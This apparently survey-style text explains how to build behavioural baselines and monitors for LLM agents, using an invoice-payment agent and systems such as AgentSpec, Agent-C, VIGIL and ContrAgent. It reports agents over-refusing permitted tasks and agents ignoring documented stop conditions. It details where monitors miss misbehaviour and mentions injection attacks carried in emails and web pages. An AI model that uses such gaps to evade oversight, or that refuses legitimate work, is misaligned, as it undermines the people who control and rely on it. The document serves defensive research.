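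The log itself can provide an estimate of what is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of orders seen exactly once ($N_1$) by the number of runs ($N$):

$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{6}{200} = 0.03$$

About 3% of future runs should therefore have an order that is absent from the log. If the agent handles 1,000 invoices a day, that is about 30 runs a day.

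We can see why this works by treating each run in turn as new and checking whether its order appears among the other 199. It does for 194 runs, because each of the three common orders occurs at least eight times. The remaining six runs have orders that occur only once, so 6 out of 200 are unfamiliar. More formally, if order $x$ has probability $p_x$, the expected value of $N_1/N$ is $\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{N-1}$, which is the probability that a new run has an order that did not occur in the previous $N-1$ runs.

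A monitor's false alarm rate is easy to underestimate if the monitor is tested on the same log it was built from. A monitor that accepts all nine orders in the log would flag none of the 200 runs. By this estimate, it would flag about 3% of new runs, even if all of them were legitimate.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs come from the same mix of invoices and the same agent. At 1,000 invoices a day, 200 runs are a fifth of a day's work. If the company recorded them on a quiet day, the estimate would not apply to the end of the month, when late invoices and corrections arrive together.

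The estimate also rests on only six one-off orders. By chance, the log could easily have contained three or ten, which would have made the estimate 15 or 50 unfamiliar runs a day. The estimate doesn't show which unfamiliar runs will be legitimate, either.

The estimate also depends on what the baseline describes. Here each order is a sequence of tool names. If the baseline included invoice numbers, nearly every run would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. A baseline built from the exact commands of Jiang and colleagues' programming agents would have the same problem, because those commands differed between attempts on every bug. A high estimate can therefore mean that the description is too detailed rather than that the log is too short.

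A related calculation gives the number of runs needed to capture a particular rare case. Suppose one legitimate invoice in 500 is a credit note, which needs its own order of calls. The chance that 200 runs include no credit notes is $0.998^{200}$, or about 67%. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 1,500 runs. In general, the number of runs required for a 95% chance is about three divided by the probability of the case.

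A single credit note is too little to learn reliably what a normal one looks like, so in practice the log needs more of them. Runs recorded in March, however many there are, will not include the year-end closing of the accounts. The company can wait for such cases to occur, run them deliberately during staging, or write rules for them.

### Bad runs and changes during recording

The software treats whatever is in the log as normal. Suppose one of the six one-off runs was R-L-P, in which the agent paid a false invoice without matching it to a purchase order. A baseline that accepts every logged sequence would accept the next such payment. The company could require a sequence to appear at least twice, which would exclude this run, but the monitor would then also flag the other one-off sequences if they recurred. The threshold also would not exclude misbehaviour that happened repeatedly, or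 that followed a common sequence and differed only in its arguments.

Someone therefore has to look for bad runs before training. If two of the 200 runs were bad, a random check of 60 would miss both about half the time. Checking every run is feasible for the invoice agent, but much less so for an agent with 50,000 runs. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable labels as a barrier to monitoring whether a system still works as intended, since labels for live systems are often late, expensive or unavailable.

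The reviewer also needs criteria for a bad run, and these will mostly be the rules that a written baseline would contain. If a company chooses to learn a baseline because nobody can agree on the rules, it will face the same disagreement when it cleans the log.

The agent must also stay the same during recording. Suppose the provider updates the model after run 120, and all six one-off orders come from the last 80 runs. If the three common orders all recur in those 80 runs, the estimate for the new version is 6/80, or 7.5%, which means 75 unfamiliar runs a day instead of 30. Combining the two versions would hide this higher rate. Participants in the NIST workshops described keeping up with vendors' rapid releases as a barrier to monitoring, so a company may struggle to keep an agent unchanged for long. If the company records the version with each run, it can separate the data later.

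### Learning periods in deployed products

A learned baseline cannot be used to judge a new agent at first, because the agent has no history. Products for human users deal with this cold-start problem by waiting. Microsoft says Entra's atypical-travel detection, which looks for sign-ins from places too far apart, learns a new user's habits for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. Another Entra detection, for unfamiliar sign-in properties such as a new device or location, stays off for at least five days and can return to learning after a long period of inactivity.

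Other products use longer periods. In Sentinel, Microsoft's security-monitoring product, customisable anomaly rules typically train for 7 to 21 days. For activity in Amazon's cloud, it compares events with windows of 7 to 180 days, depending on the measure, according to Microsoft. Oort's *Microsoft Entra ID Admin Activity Anomaly* describes a detection that compares administrators' actions with those of the previous 90 days.

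These periods do not transfer directly to agents. If the invoice agent signs in once for each of its 1,000 daily runs, it reaches ten logins in about a quarter of an hour. Fourteen days would give it 14,000 runs, which is more than enough for the credit notes, but might not include a month end. A learning period for an agent therefore needs both a minimum number of runs and enough calendar time to include important events.

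Microsoft's detections for agents have a Learning Mode too. According to the June 2026 text in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, this mode suppresses behavioural alerts for agents without enough history, when they are new or after they have been inactive. A separate detection looks for malicious behaviour in the meantime. The text gives no number of days or runs, so a customer cannot tell from it when behavioural alerts will begin.

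An earlier version of the documentation from Microsoft mentioned a baseline but no learning period either. It listed six detections for agents. Two compare an agent with its own past: one flags access to resources it does not usually use, and the other an unusual number of sign-ins. The remaining four need no such history:

- failed attempts to reach resources that the agent has no permission to use
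- sign-ins on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky
- an administrator's confirmation that someone has compromised the agent
- activity that matches known attacks

All six concern identity and access. The invoice agent could use its usual account and resources to pay $7,000 without approval, and nothing about the payment would trigger either of the two behavioural detections. A company that buys such a product still needs a baseline for what the agent does after it signs in.

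A monitoring system can also compare a new agent with its peers. Sentinel's behaviour analytics compare users and other entities with their own past, with similar entities and with the whole organisation. A peer baseline shortens the wait but, like any baseline for a class, is less specific. Written rules require no wait for the behaviour they cover.

### Prerequisites by approach

| Prerequisite | Written baseline | Learned baseline |
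|---|---|---|
| Inventory, owner and agent identity | Needed | Needed |
| Trace fields | Those that the rules use | All those in which misbehaviour could appear |
| Record from outside the agent | Needed to find unlogged violations | Also needed to keep incomplete runs out of the training data |
| Knowledge of the workflow | Somebody can describe it | Enough to recognise a bad run |
| Authority | To decide what the agent may do | To decide which past runs were legitimate |
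| Past runs | None | Enough to leave few unfamiliar orders; about 3% remain after 200 runs of the invoice agent |
| Rare legitimate cases | Somebody thinks of them | The log contains them |
| Bad runs in the log | No effect on the rules | Somebody must remove them |
| New model or prompt | Rules still apply if the policy is the same | Needs new runs, or proof that behaviour is unchanged |
| Earliest use | First run | After the learning period |

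## Writing the baseline by hand

People can write rules for an agent in several forms, from a list of permitted tools to formulas about the order of events. More expressive forms are harder to write correctly, so it makes sense to use the simplest one that can express the rule. For the invoice agent, a list of permitted tools is enough to forbid editing supplier records, but the approval rule needs a more expressive form.

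### Lists and workflow maps

The simplest written baseline lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may pass. One entry for the invoice agent might allow payments of up to $50,000. The monitor compares each call with the list and needs no memory of earlier calls. Progent, a system for controlling agents' privileges, works this way. But such a list cannot allow a $9,000 payment after approval and forbid it otherwise, because the payment call is the same in both cases.

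A control-flow graph adds some memory by specifying which tool call may follow which. A graph of the invoice agent's three common call sequences starts at R and has six arrows: R→L, L→M, L→E, M→P, M→A and A→P. Runs may end at P or E. The graph rules out R-L-P, where the agent pays without matching the order, and R-L-M-P-A, where it asks for approval after paying. It also rules out a harmless second lookup until somebody adds an arrow from L to itself.

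This graph covers only consecutive calls. Suppose a manager approves a $9,000 invoice, the purchasing department then corrects the order, and the agent matches the invoice again before paying. To allow R-L-M-A-M-P, the company must add an arrow from A to M. The run then ends with M→P, just like a run with no approval.

The company could draw M twice, once for before approval and once for after, and put conditions about the amount on the arrows. But each additional yes-or-no fact can double the size of the graph, so ten facts could require 1,024 copies of a tool. With temporal logic, people write each rule separately and software builds the graph.

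### A logic for runs that end

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs, using sequences that never end. In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi defined finite-trace temporal logic (LTLf), a version for finite sequences. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies LTLf to agents' tool calls.

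The starting point is a set of basic statements, each of which is true or false of any single call. The approval rule needs two:

- $p$: this call pays more than $5,000.
- $a$: this call requests approval, and a manager grants it.

Formulas combine basic statements with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$), as in ordinary logic. Four further operators refer to other positions in the run. If the run has $n$ calls, their meaning at position $i$ is as follows:

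| Formula | Name | When it is true at position $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ | next | There is a position $i+1$, and $\varphi$ is true there |
| $F\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ is true at $i$ or at some later position |
| $G\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ is true at every position from $i$ to $n$ |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ is true at some position $k \geq i$, and $\varphi$ is true at every position from $i$ to $k-1$ |

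A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. "A payment over $5,000 occurs only if approval came earlier in the run" then becomes

$$(\neg p \; U \; a) \;\vee\; G\neg p$$

The left half means that approval comes at some point and no large payment comes before it. The right half means that the run contains no large payment. The formula needs the right half because "until" requires approval to happen. With only the left half, an ordinary $1,200 payment without approval would break the rule.

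Some systems add an operator for the past, $\Diamond^-$, meaning "at some earlier position". The rule is then $G(p \rightarrow \Diamond^- a)$, which is closer to the English sentence. The two formulas are equivalent here because no call is both a payment and a request for approval.

### The approval rule on a $9,000 invoice

Suppose the agent handles a $9,000 invoice in the order R-L-M-P. The right half of the formula is false because $p$ is true at position 4. The left half requires a position where $a$ is true, and there is none. Both halves are false, so the run breaks the rule.

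This calculation uses the finished run, but the monitor has to decide before the money leaves. Software therefore translates the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a fixed response to each event. The automaton for this rule has three states:

- In Waiting, where every run starts, approval leads to Approved and a large payment leads to Broken. Any other call leaves the state unchanged.
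- In Approved, no later call can break the rule.
- In Broken, no later call can repair it.

| Position | Proposed call | $p$ | $a$ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | false | false | Waiting |
| 2 | L | false | false | Waiting |
| 3 | M | false | false | Waiting |
| 4 | P, $9,000 | true | false | Broken |

At position 4, the monitor computes the next state before the payment tool runs. That state is Broken, so the monitor blocks the call. If the agent then gets approval, the state changes to Approved and the same payment can go ahead. The monitor needs to store only the current state, so checking each call takes no more computation in a long run than in a short one.

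Not every rule allows this kind of prevention. Suppose the company wants a confirmation email after every payment, written $G(\text{pay} \rightarrow F\,\text{email})$. Just after a payment the formula is false, but an email could still make it true. Xiao and colleagues distinguish this temporary state from one where no continuation can make the formula true, and their monitor blocks a call only if it would lead to the permanent state. If no email is sent, the violation becomes definite only when the run ends, after the agent has paid.

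Like the example approval policy of Kaptein and colleagues, the formula does not tie an approval to a specific invoice and amount. Once the state is Approved, it stays Approved, whichever invoice and amount the manager approved. Some of the systems below have notation for tying an approval to a specific invoice and amount.

### AgentSpec: trigger, condition and response

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides each rule into a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers the rule, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider.

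For the invoice agent, the trigger would be a payment, and the conditions would be an amount over $5,000 and no earlier approval. AgentSpec's rule language has no operators for the order of events, but each condition is a Python function that can receive the run so far, so a programmer could write one that searches the run for an approval. The head of accounts payable would find the short rule reassuring but probably could not read the Python code that determines whether it works.

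Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules by hand for a benchmark of 750 risky coding instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. They report intercepting over 90% of unsafe code.

In tests with agents that carry out physical tasks, AgentSpec's rules stopped every hazardous task, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. These are good results, but they only show how well AgentSpec handles risks that somebody has foreseen, because the rules came from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that the tests contained.

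### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervenes earlier. Its rules use five main forms: Before, After, Seq (one call and then another), Forall and Exists. In its notation, the stricter approval rule would look roughly like this:

```
Before(pay(invoice = i, amount = m), m > 5000,
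       f: request_approval(invoice = j, amount = n),
       output(f) == "approved" && i == j && n >= m)
```

A rule can require that any payment over $5,000 come after an approval request that returned "approved" for the same invoice and at least the same amount. Rules can also depend on facts in the tools' own databases. In a retail example, a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card, and the monitor reads the original method from the order records.

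Once a language model has written a complete tool call, with the tool's name and arguments, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run. It then passes the record to a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. If no continuation of the run could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. After a set number of failures, it records an error instead.

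Agent-C can go back to the middle of a call only if it has the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Commercial providers do not expose all of them, so with their models Agent-C has to request the whole call again, and the model has to process the entire prompt again. The delay therefore depends heavily on how often the model proposes something forbidden.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies with the rules so far, it will still comply after any tool call that Agent-C allows. They tested the system on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks, with rules they wrote from the policy documents. They added 34 tasks in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

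The share of tasks that the agents completed without breaking policy rose too, from 71.8% to 75.2% and from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C therefore enabled more of these completions than it prevented by blocking any legitimate calls. The 100% result is expected given the proof, but it applies to the rules as the researchers wrote them, so Agent-C would enforce a rule that misstates the policy just as perfectly.

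### VIGIL: policies from documentation

Writing rules by hand becomes tedious when an agent uses dozens of skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that give it new abilities. A skill's documentation often contains rules in plain English, such as an instruction to validate an archive before deleting the original files. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to translate these rules.

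VIGIL first converts the agent's calls into events with named arguments. The model then drafts policies, and software rejects any draft that refers to actions, argument names or values that don't occur in the run. Finally, a constraint solver compares each policy with the recorded events. If they contradict each other, the solver returns a smallest set of conflicting conditions, which identifies the call at fault.

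The policy language has six ready-made forms:

- An action never happens.
- An action happens only after another.
- An action requires a later response.
- An action requires a response within a set number of steps.
- A problem must be resolved by the end of the run.
- After a trigger, an action is forbidden until something else happens.

The approval rule is an example of "only after". A variable can require the approval and the payment to concern the same invoice.

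Li and colleagues compared four monitors on 152 runs that they had labelled by hand.

| Monitor | Bad runs flagged (of 72) | Legitimate runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL had a recall of 95.8% and a false alarm rate of 10%. When the researchers removed its ability to read arguments inside commands and scripts, recall fell to 63.9%, so much of its advantage came from the detail in its events rather than logic alone.

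The comparison somewhat favours VIGIL. Li and colleagues excluded runs with ambiguous documentation or insufficient evidence, which a monitor in a real company would have to handle. They also limited AgentSpec to rules about the pending call and its immediate context. A Python condition that searched the whole run might have caught more. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually revealed the violation, VIGIL's lead over the next best monitor almost disappeared.

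In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. One involved a Databricks skill whose documentation requires the agent to stop if the command-line program is missing or too old. The agent continued even though its version check did not return an acceptable result.

VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, of which the translation took 4.05 seconds and the solver 0.27. A company could translate each skill's documentation once and keep the result, which would remove most of the delay and let someone read the policies before they take effect.

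### Contracts

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, expresses rules as contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent itself, both written in temporal logic. For the invoice agent, the assumption might be that the approval system returns valid answers, and the guarantee would be the approval rule. If the approval system fails, the monitor reports a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent. Whoever investigates the alarm can then see that the approval system needs repair, and that the agent doesn't need to be retrained or restricted.

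People can write contracts directly, or a language model can draft them from policy documents. Software translates each draft back into English for a person to review. It also checks whether contracts conflict, for example when one requires an email after every payment and another forbids sending email.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement in seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a hotel, with 40 tasks in each. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The organisation's procedures permitted some tasks and not others.

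| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model prevented as many forbidden tasks as the contracts did, but it also stopped most of the legitimate work. ContrAgent checked each call in about a tenth of a millisecond, with 38 to 65 contracts loaded.

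They also replayed recorded attacks on 22 models, which used text in an email or web page to try to redirect the agent. The contracts blocked consequential calls whose target came from such text, unless the target was legitimate for the task. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the contracts interfered with 0.8% of legitimate work. However, the researchers took the legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a company has no such list for invoices it has yet to receive. Two of the three authors list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, which publishes the software that ContrAgent grew out of.

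Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) also states required behaviour as contracts. Xiao and colleagues describe its definition of contract satisfaction as probabilistic, whereas ContrAgent gives a definite verdict on every contract. A definite verdict is more useful for a rule about a single $9,000 payment.

### The case for written rules

A written rule needs no past runs, so the approval rule covers the agent's first large payment. A learned baseline would be based only on the 36 R-L-M-A-P runs in the log.

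Written rules also give a reason for each alarm. ContrAgent can notify the agent that its refund was rejected and that it must check the policy first, which often lets the agent correct itself. A clerk who reads "payment of $9,000 without approval" knows what to do next, but would learn much less from "unusual sequence, score 0.93".

The strongest argument for writing the baseline by hand is that a monitor can guarantee that an agent follows the written rules, even if the model changes. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the agent's model with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rules in the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while the contracts still prevented 98%. The contracts did not make the weaker model more capable, though, and it completed only 68% of permitted tasks.

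The contracts also worked better than prompted rules when policies were long. With contracts, an agent completed all the permitted tasks that had ten or more constraints. With the rules in its prompt instead, it completed only 18% of them, because it refused too much.

The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through the monitor, the recorded events are correct, and the formula expresses what the company wants. A proof about the solver does not establish any of these conditions.

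### Gaps in the rules

The main objection to a written baseline is that its writers cannot anticipate everything. Xiao and colleagues' contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same customer-service benchmark. Correcting the most influential basic statement in the formulas, whether the forbidden action had succeeded, raised the figure only to 75.4%. They conclude that the contracts missed the remaining quarter because none of them covered the behaviour, not because events were misread.

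For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, the contracts caught only 54.7% of 95 recorded unsafe runs. This is much lower than the 98% in the live test, but that figure includes forbidden tasks that the agent would have refused without any contracts. The recorded runs are therefore better evidence of how complete a set of rules is.

Some behaviour never appears as a tool call. In one run that VIGIL missed, a script wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required a check between the two steps, but the monitor recorded only that the agent had run the script. Of the attacks that got past ContrAgent, 82% involved no malicious call. Some only changed the agent's reply.

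Defenders can reply that a company does not need a rule for everything. Most of the invoice agent's tools only read or compare records. The agent can lose money only through P and leak data to suppliers only through E, so a few strict conditions on those two calls cover the worst outcomes, however strangely the agent behaves beforehand. To deal with scripts, Li and colleagues propose recording activity inside the sandbox more closely. After an incident, a new rule prevents a repeat.

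These replies work well for narrow agents. They are less convincing for an agent with a shell, since a single command can delete files, send data or start another program, and it is hard to say which commands are consequential.

### The labour of writing and maintaining them

Somebody has to write the rules and update them when tools or policies change, but Wang and colleagues argue that one rule can cover many cases. Their 25 coding rules each covered an average of 30 scenarios, and a single rule about pouring liquids prevented 96 hazardous tasks.

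However, counting rules understates the work. The rule about pouring depends on a function that checks the target against a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. Agent-C's refund rule needs the tool's developer to supply a function that compares payment methods. For the invoice agent, "the account in the supplier's record" is only a few words in a rule, but a programmer has to connect it to the right database field and keep the connection working.

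The company can at least keep its rules when it replaces the agent's model, so the work of writing them remains useful after each update.

### Terms that no event settles

A rule that the agent may send suppliers only "relevant" information is like "pay only genuine invoices" in that no field in the log shows whether the agent followed it. If the company instead lists the fields that emails may contain, the new rule will forbid some relevant information and allow some irrelevant information.

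Xiao and colleagues mostly leave such terms out. For one set of policy documents, they wrote contracts for the 37 rules that a program could decide from tool names, arguments and order, and omitted those that needed facts from a database. They say that harm in free text needs a separate check. AgentSpec can instead refer the decision to a person or a language model, which is sensible for an odd email but no longer provides a guarantee.

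Precise rules can also cover things that hardly matter. The policies in that test forbade an agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Between 97% and 99% of Claude 3.7's otherwise successful runs broke this rule. Anyone who received an alarm for each violation would soon stop reading the alarms, including those about real problems.

### Errors in translation

Letting a model write the rules saves time but introduces a new source of error. In one of VIGIL's false alarms, the documentation restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model dropped the word "bulk" from the rule. The monitor then flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment.

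Wang and colleagues saw similar failures when OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for AgentSpec. Given the instruction "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", the model banned all pouring, including watering plants. Other rules were too narrow, such as one meant to protect important configuration files that covered only the files named in the examples. o1's rules caught 87% of the risky code, and for physical tasks they had a reported precision of 95.6% and recall of 71.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people should state requirements more precisely, which is good advice but means people must do more of the work themselves.

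Automatic checks catch only some mistakes. VIGIL rejects a policy that refers to an unknown action, but the calendar rule used real actions and correct syntax. Translating the formula back into English, as ContrAgent does, gives a reviewer a better chance of noticing a missing word.

People make mistakes with formulas too. If someone left out the right half of the approval formula, the rule would require approval in every run. It would flag the 150 R-L-M-P runs and the 8 R-L-E runs, at least 79% of the log, so a trial on old runs would reveal the mistake at once. A rule that is too weak is harder to notice because it raises no alarms.

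Rules that are correct separately can also have unintended effects together. Kamath and colleagues warn that this can happen when people chain several Before rules. Suppose a company wants a match, then approval, then payment, and writes "approval before payment" and "match before approval". An invoice with no purchase order can't be matched, so the agent can never request approval for it, even just to have a manager decide what to do.

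### Prohibitions and full descriptions

Most of these systems prohibit certain actions or attach conditions to them and allow everything else, so they do not describe normal behaviour. If the invoice agent sent one supplier 40 identical emails, it would break neither the approval rule nor the rule about matching orders, so the monitor would miss the anomaly.

If the baseline is a full description of allowed behaviour, the monitor flags everything else by default. Progent's lists work this way, and in Li and colleagues' test, all 47 of its false alarms came from harmless calls that were not on the lists. They were missing because the documentation rarely named every safe command, file and argument. A company would soon switch off a monitor that blocked 59% of legitimate runs.

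A narrow agent creates much less checking work. With a graph of the invoice agent's three common orders, a clerk would have about 30 runs a day to check, which may be acceptable if the monitor only raises alarms rather than blocking payments. The company could also apply the strict default to payments alone. Every payment would then need a permitted history, but the agent could repeat lookups or read the invoice twice without causing an alarm.

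Ko's 1990s specifications for Unix programs fully described each program's normal behaviour, but those programs had limited jobs and fixed code. For an agent with open-ended tasks, a full description would have to come from records of what it does.

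## Learning the baseline from logged runs

Software can build a baseline by counting what an agent did in past runs. The simplest version is a control-flow graph where a number on each arrow shows how common that step is. Newer research systems also learn which inputs a tool normally receives, which conditions normally lead to an action, or whether a run's steps suit its task.

### Counting which call follows which

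Take the 194 runs in which the invoice agent followed one of its three common orders. After looking up the supplier (L), it matched the order (M) in 186 runs and emailed the supplier (E) in the other 8. After matching the order, it paid (P) in 150 runs and requested approval (A) in 36. Software can use these counts to estimate the probability that event $y$ comes directly after call $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{n(x, y) + 1}{n(x) + 7}$$

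Here $n(x, y)$ is the number of times $y$ came directly after $x$, and $n(x)$ is the number of times $x$ occurred. The 7 is the number of possible next events (the six tools and the end of the run). Adding one to each count gives a small probability to steps that are missing from the log. Otherwise, the model would give them zero probability, and 194 runs are not enough to show that a step is impossible.

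The agent never paid straight after a lookup, so the probability of that step is $(0+1)/(194+7) = 1/201$, or about 0.5%. The probability of payment after order matching is $(150+1)/(186+7) = 151/193$, or about 78%.

A monitor can convert each probability into a surprise score, $-\ln P(y \mid x)$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Payment after a lookup scores 5.3, and payment after order matching scores 0.25. An event with probability 1 would score zero, and halving the probability adds about 0.69 to the score.

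The logarithm makes it easier to score whole runs. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which quickly becomes tiny. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so a run's surprise is the sum of its steps' scores.

| Step | Times in the log | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, then order match | 186 | 187/201 | 0.07 |
| Order match, then payment | 150 | 151/193 | 0.25 |
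| Order match, then approval | 36 | 37/193 | 1.65 |
| Email, then payment | 0 | 1/15 | 2.71 |
| Lookup, then email | 8 | 9/201 | 3.11 |
| Lookup, then second lookup | 0 | 1/201 | 5.30 |
| Lookup, then payment | 0 | 1/201 | 5.30 |

With a threshold of 4, the monitor would accept every step in the three common orders and flag a payment straight after a lookup. It would also flag a harmless second lookup, which has the same score. Neither step occurred in the logged runs, and the counts contain no information about which one could cost the company money.

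The same threshold would miss a payment straight after an email, although that never occurred either. The log contains only eight emails, so the seven added counts make up almost half of the total, and the payment scores lower than a legitimate email after a lookup. A low score can therefore mean that the log contains too little evidence rather than that a step is normal.

The unapproved $7,000 payment in the order R-L-M-P (R is the call that reads the invoice) is also not flagged, because the counts don't include the amount. Suppose the 36 runs with approval were the only ones over $5,000, and the company makes a separate table for them. Payment straight after order matching then has a probability of 1/43 and a score of 3.8, which is still below the threshold of 4. A table based on fewer runs therefore needs a lower threshold.

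The monitor also has to combine the scores of a run's steps into one score. Averaging them can hide a single bad step. If a run has 30 ordinary steps that score 0.1 each and one that scores 5.3, it averages 0.27, which is lower than the 1.2 of a normal R-L-E run. Using the highest score in the run avoids this.

Counting pairs of calls, like a hand-written control-flow graph, ignores everything before the latest call. If the invoice agent matches a corrected order again after approval, the payment that follows looks the same as an unapproved one.

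When an agent's steps are more varied, they need some preparation before software can count them. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a company's system that groups similar steps, including messages and tool results, into clusters. Each run then becomes a sequence of clusters, and software can analyse the moves between them. Dar suggests anomaly detection as one use for these sequences, but warns that old clusters may fit new runs badly if the agent's behaviour changes.

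### AgentGuardian: learning paths and inputs

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns limits on the inputs to each tool as well as the order of calls. During staging, people give the agent valid tasks while a monitor records its prompts, reasoning and replies. Software then writes a policy for each tool.

The policy starts with a control-flow graph, which has an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one run. The policy also lists the sequences of calls that may lead up to each tool, so it takes more of the earlier calls into account than a table of pairs does. For one research agent, it allowed a web search only after the agent had listed the files in a folder and read at least one of them. The graph contains no probabilities, so a path that occurred once is as acceptable as one that occurred 50 times.

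The software then converts each call into 150 numbers and groups calls with similar numbers into clusters. Of the 150 numbers, 144 represent text, such as the agent's reasoning and the tool's input. The other six represent token counts, the time of day and the time taken. For an AI travel agent, calls mentioning "New York", "Washington" and "Chicago" might form a cluster of US cities.

Finally, the software generalises each cluster into a rule. For text, it looks for shared beginnings and endings and turns them into a regular expression, a pattern that a program can match against new text. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, merges overlapping patterns. For token counts and times, the software sets limits based on the values in the log.

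Before a tool runs, AgentGuardian checks that the graph allows the path and that the input fits the rule for at least one cluster. If either check fails, it raises an alert and reports the violation to the agent's model, or stops the agent in serious cases.

These separate checks would probably miss the unapproved $7,000 payment. R-L-M-P is an allowed path, and $7,000 is a normal amount because the log contains approved payments of that size. Neither check covers the combination of path and amount. AgentGuardian also treats the tool's input, including the amount, as text, and a text pattern is a poor way to express "more than $5,000".

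Unlike a neural network, AgentGuardian produces rules that a person can read and edit, which matters because the rules can be wrong. Abaev and colleagues describe one example rule as limiting an agent to text files in two folders. But the last alternative in the printed pattern matches any path without spaces, so the agent could also read text files in other folders.

Abaev and colleagues tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent, both of which used GPT-4.1. For each application, they generated 100 legitimate inputs, used 60 for staging, and tested on the other 40 plus ten bad inputs.

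AgentGuardian missed 2 of the 20 bad cases (90% recall) and rejected 8 of the 80 legitimate ones (a 10% false alarm rate). With only 20 bad cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 68% to 99%. Some of the bad inputs were also easy to recognise, such as an email address with two @ signs.

Four of the eight false rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times. The test allowed values up to twice the learned limit, but some inputs were five times as long as expected and some processing times ten times as long. The other four involved legitimate workflows that had not occurred during staging.

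The system also flagged six other runs with legitimate inputs, in which the agent invented file names or chose irrelevant tools. Abaev and colleagues count these separately because the agent had made a mistake. This is reasonable, but a clerk would still have had to check 14 alarms from 80 legitimate tasks.

The text patterns depended heavily on the amount of staging data. For a tool that writes files, patterns learned from 10 samples accepted almost anything, while those learned from 60 were much more restrictive. Ten varied inputs probably have too little in common for the software to find a useful pattern. But more runs make the graph less restrictive, because each new path adds to what the agent may do.

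AgentGuardian assumes that nothing bad happens during staging. Abaev and colleagues suggest excluding rare inputs or having IT staff review them, but neither step would remove an error the agent makes often. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the number of legitimate tasks that went wrong rose from 4 to 24 for the research assistant and from 2 to 13 for the IT agent. They found that smaller models' planning errors got into the staging logs and led to worse policies.

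### TraceAegis: learning small units of work

An agent can often carry out the steps of a legitimate task in many orders. *TraceAegis* gives the example of a clinic agent that reads a patient's symptoms and fetches a checklist from each relevant department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it can contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. With 18 departments and up to three needed per patient, there are 5,220 possible sequences, and few logs would contain them all.

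TraceAegis deals with this by inferring a level for each tool from the log. It first gives each tool a provisional level, which is the earliest position the tool takes in any run. If psychiatry is fourth in one run and third in another, its level is three. The software then rechecks the other runs that contain the tool, and repeats this until no level changes. For the clinic agent, the two tools that interpret symptoms have levels one and two, and all the departments share level three.

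It then splits each run into execution units that contain one tool from each level. A run that interprets the symptoms and contacts two departments becomes two units, one for each department. The order of the departments no longer matters, and the baseline needs only 18 units instead of 5,220 orders.

A language model turns each unit into a rule that connects conditions with an action, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then combines rules that have the same sequence of tools, so knee pain and arm pain become alternative reasons for an orthopaedic visit. It is instructed to keep conditions that appear in most examples and remove outliers. This simplifies the rules but could also remove a rare, legitimate reason for a visit.

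To check a new run, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and looks for each unit in the baseline. If a unit is new, it flags the run. Otherwise, a language model compares the conditions with the learned rule. Sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the check on order but should fail the check on conditions.

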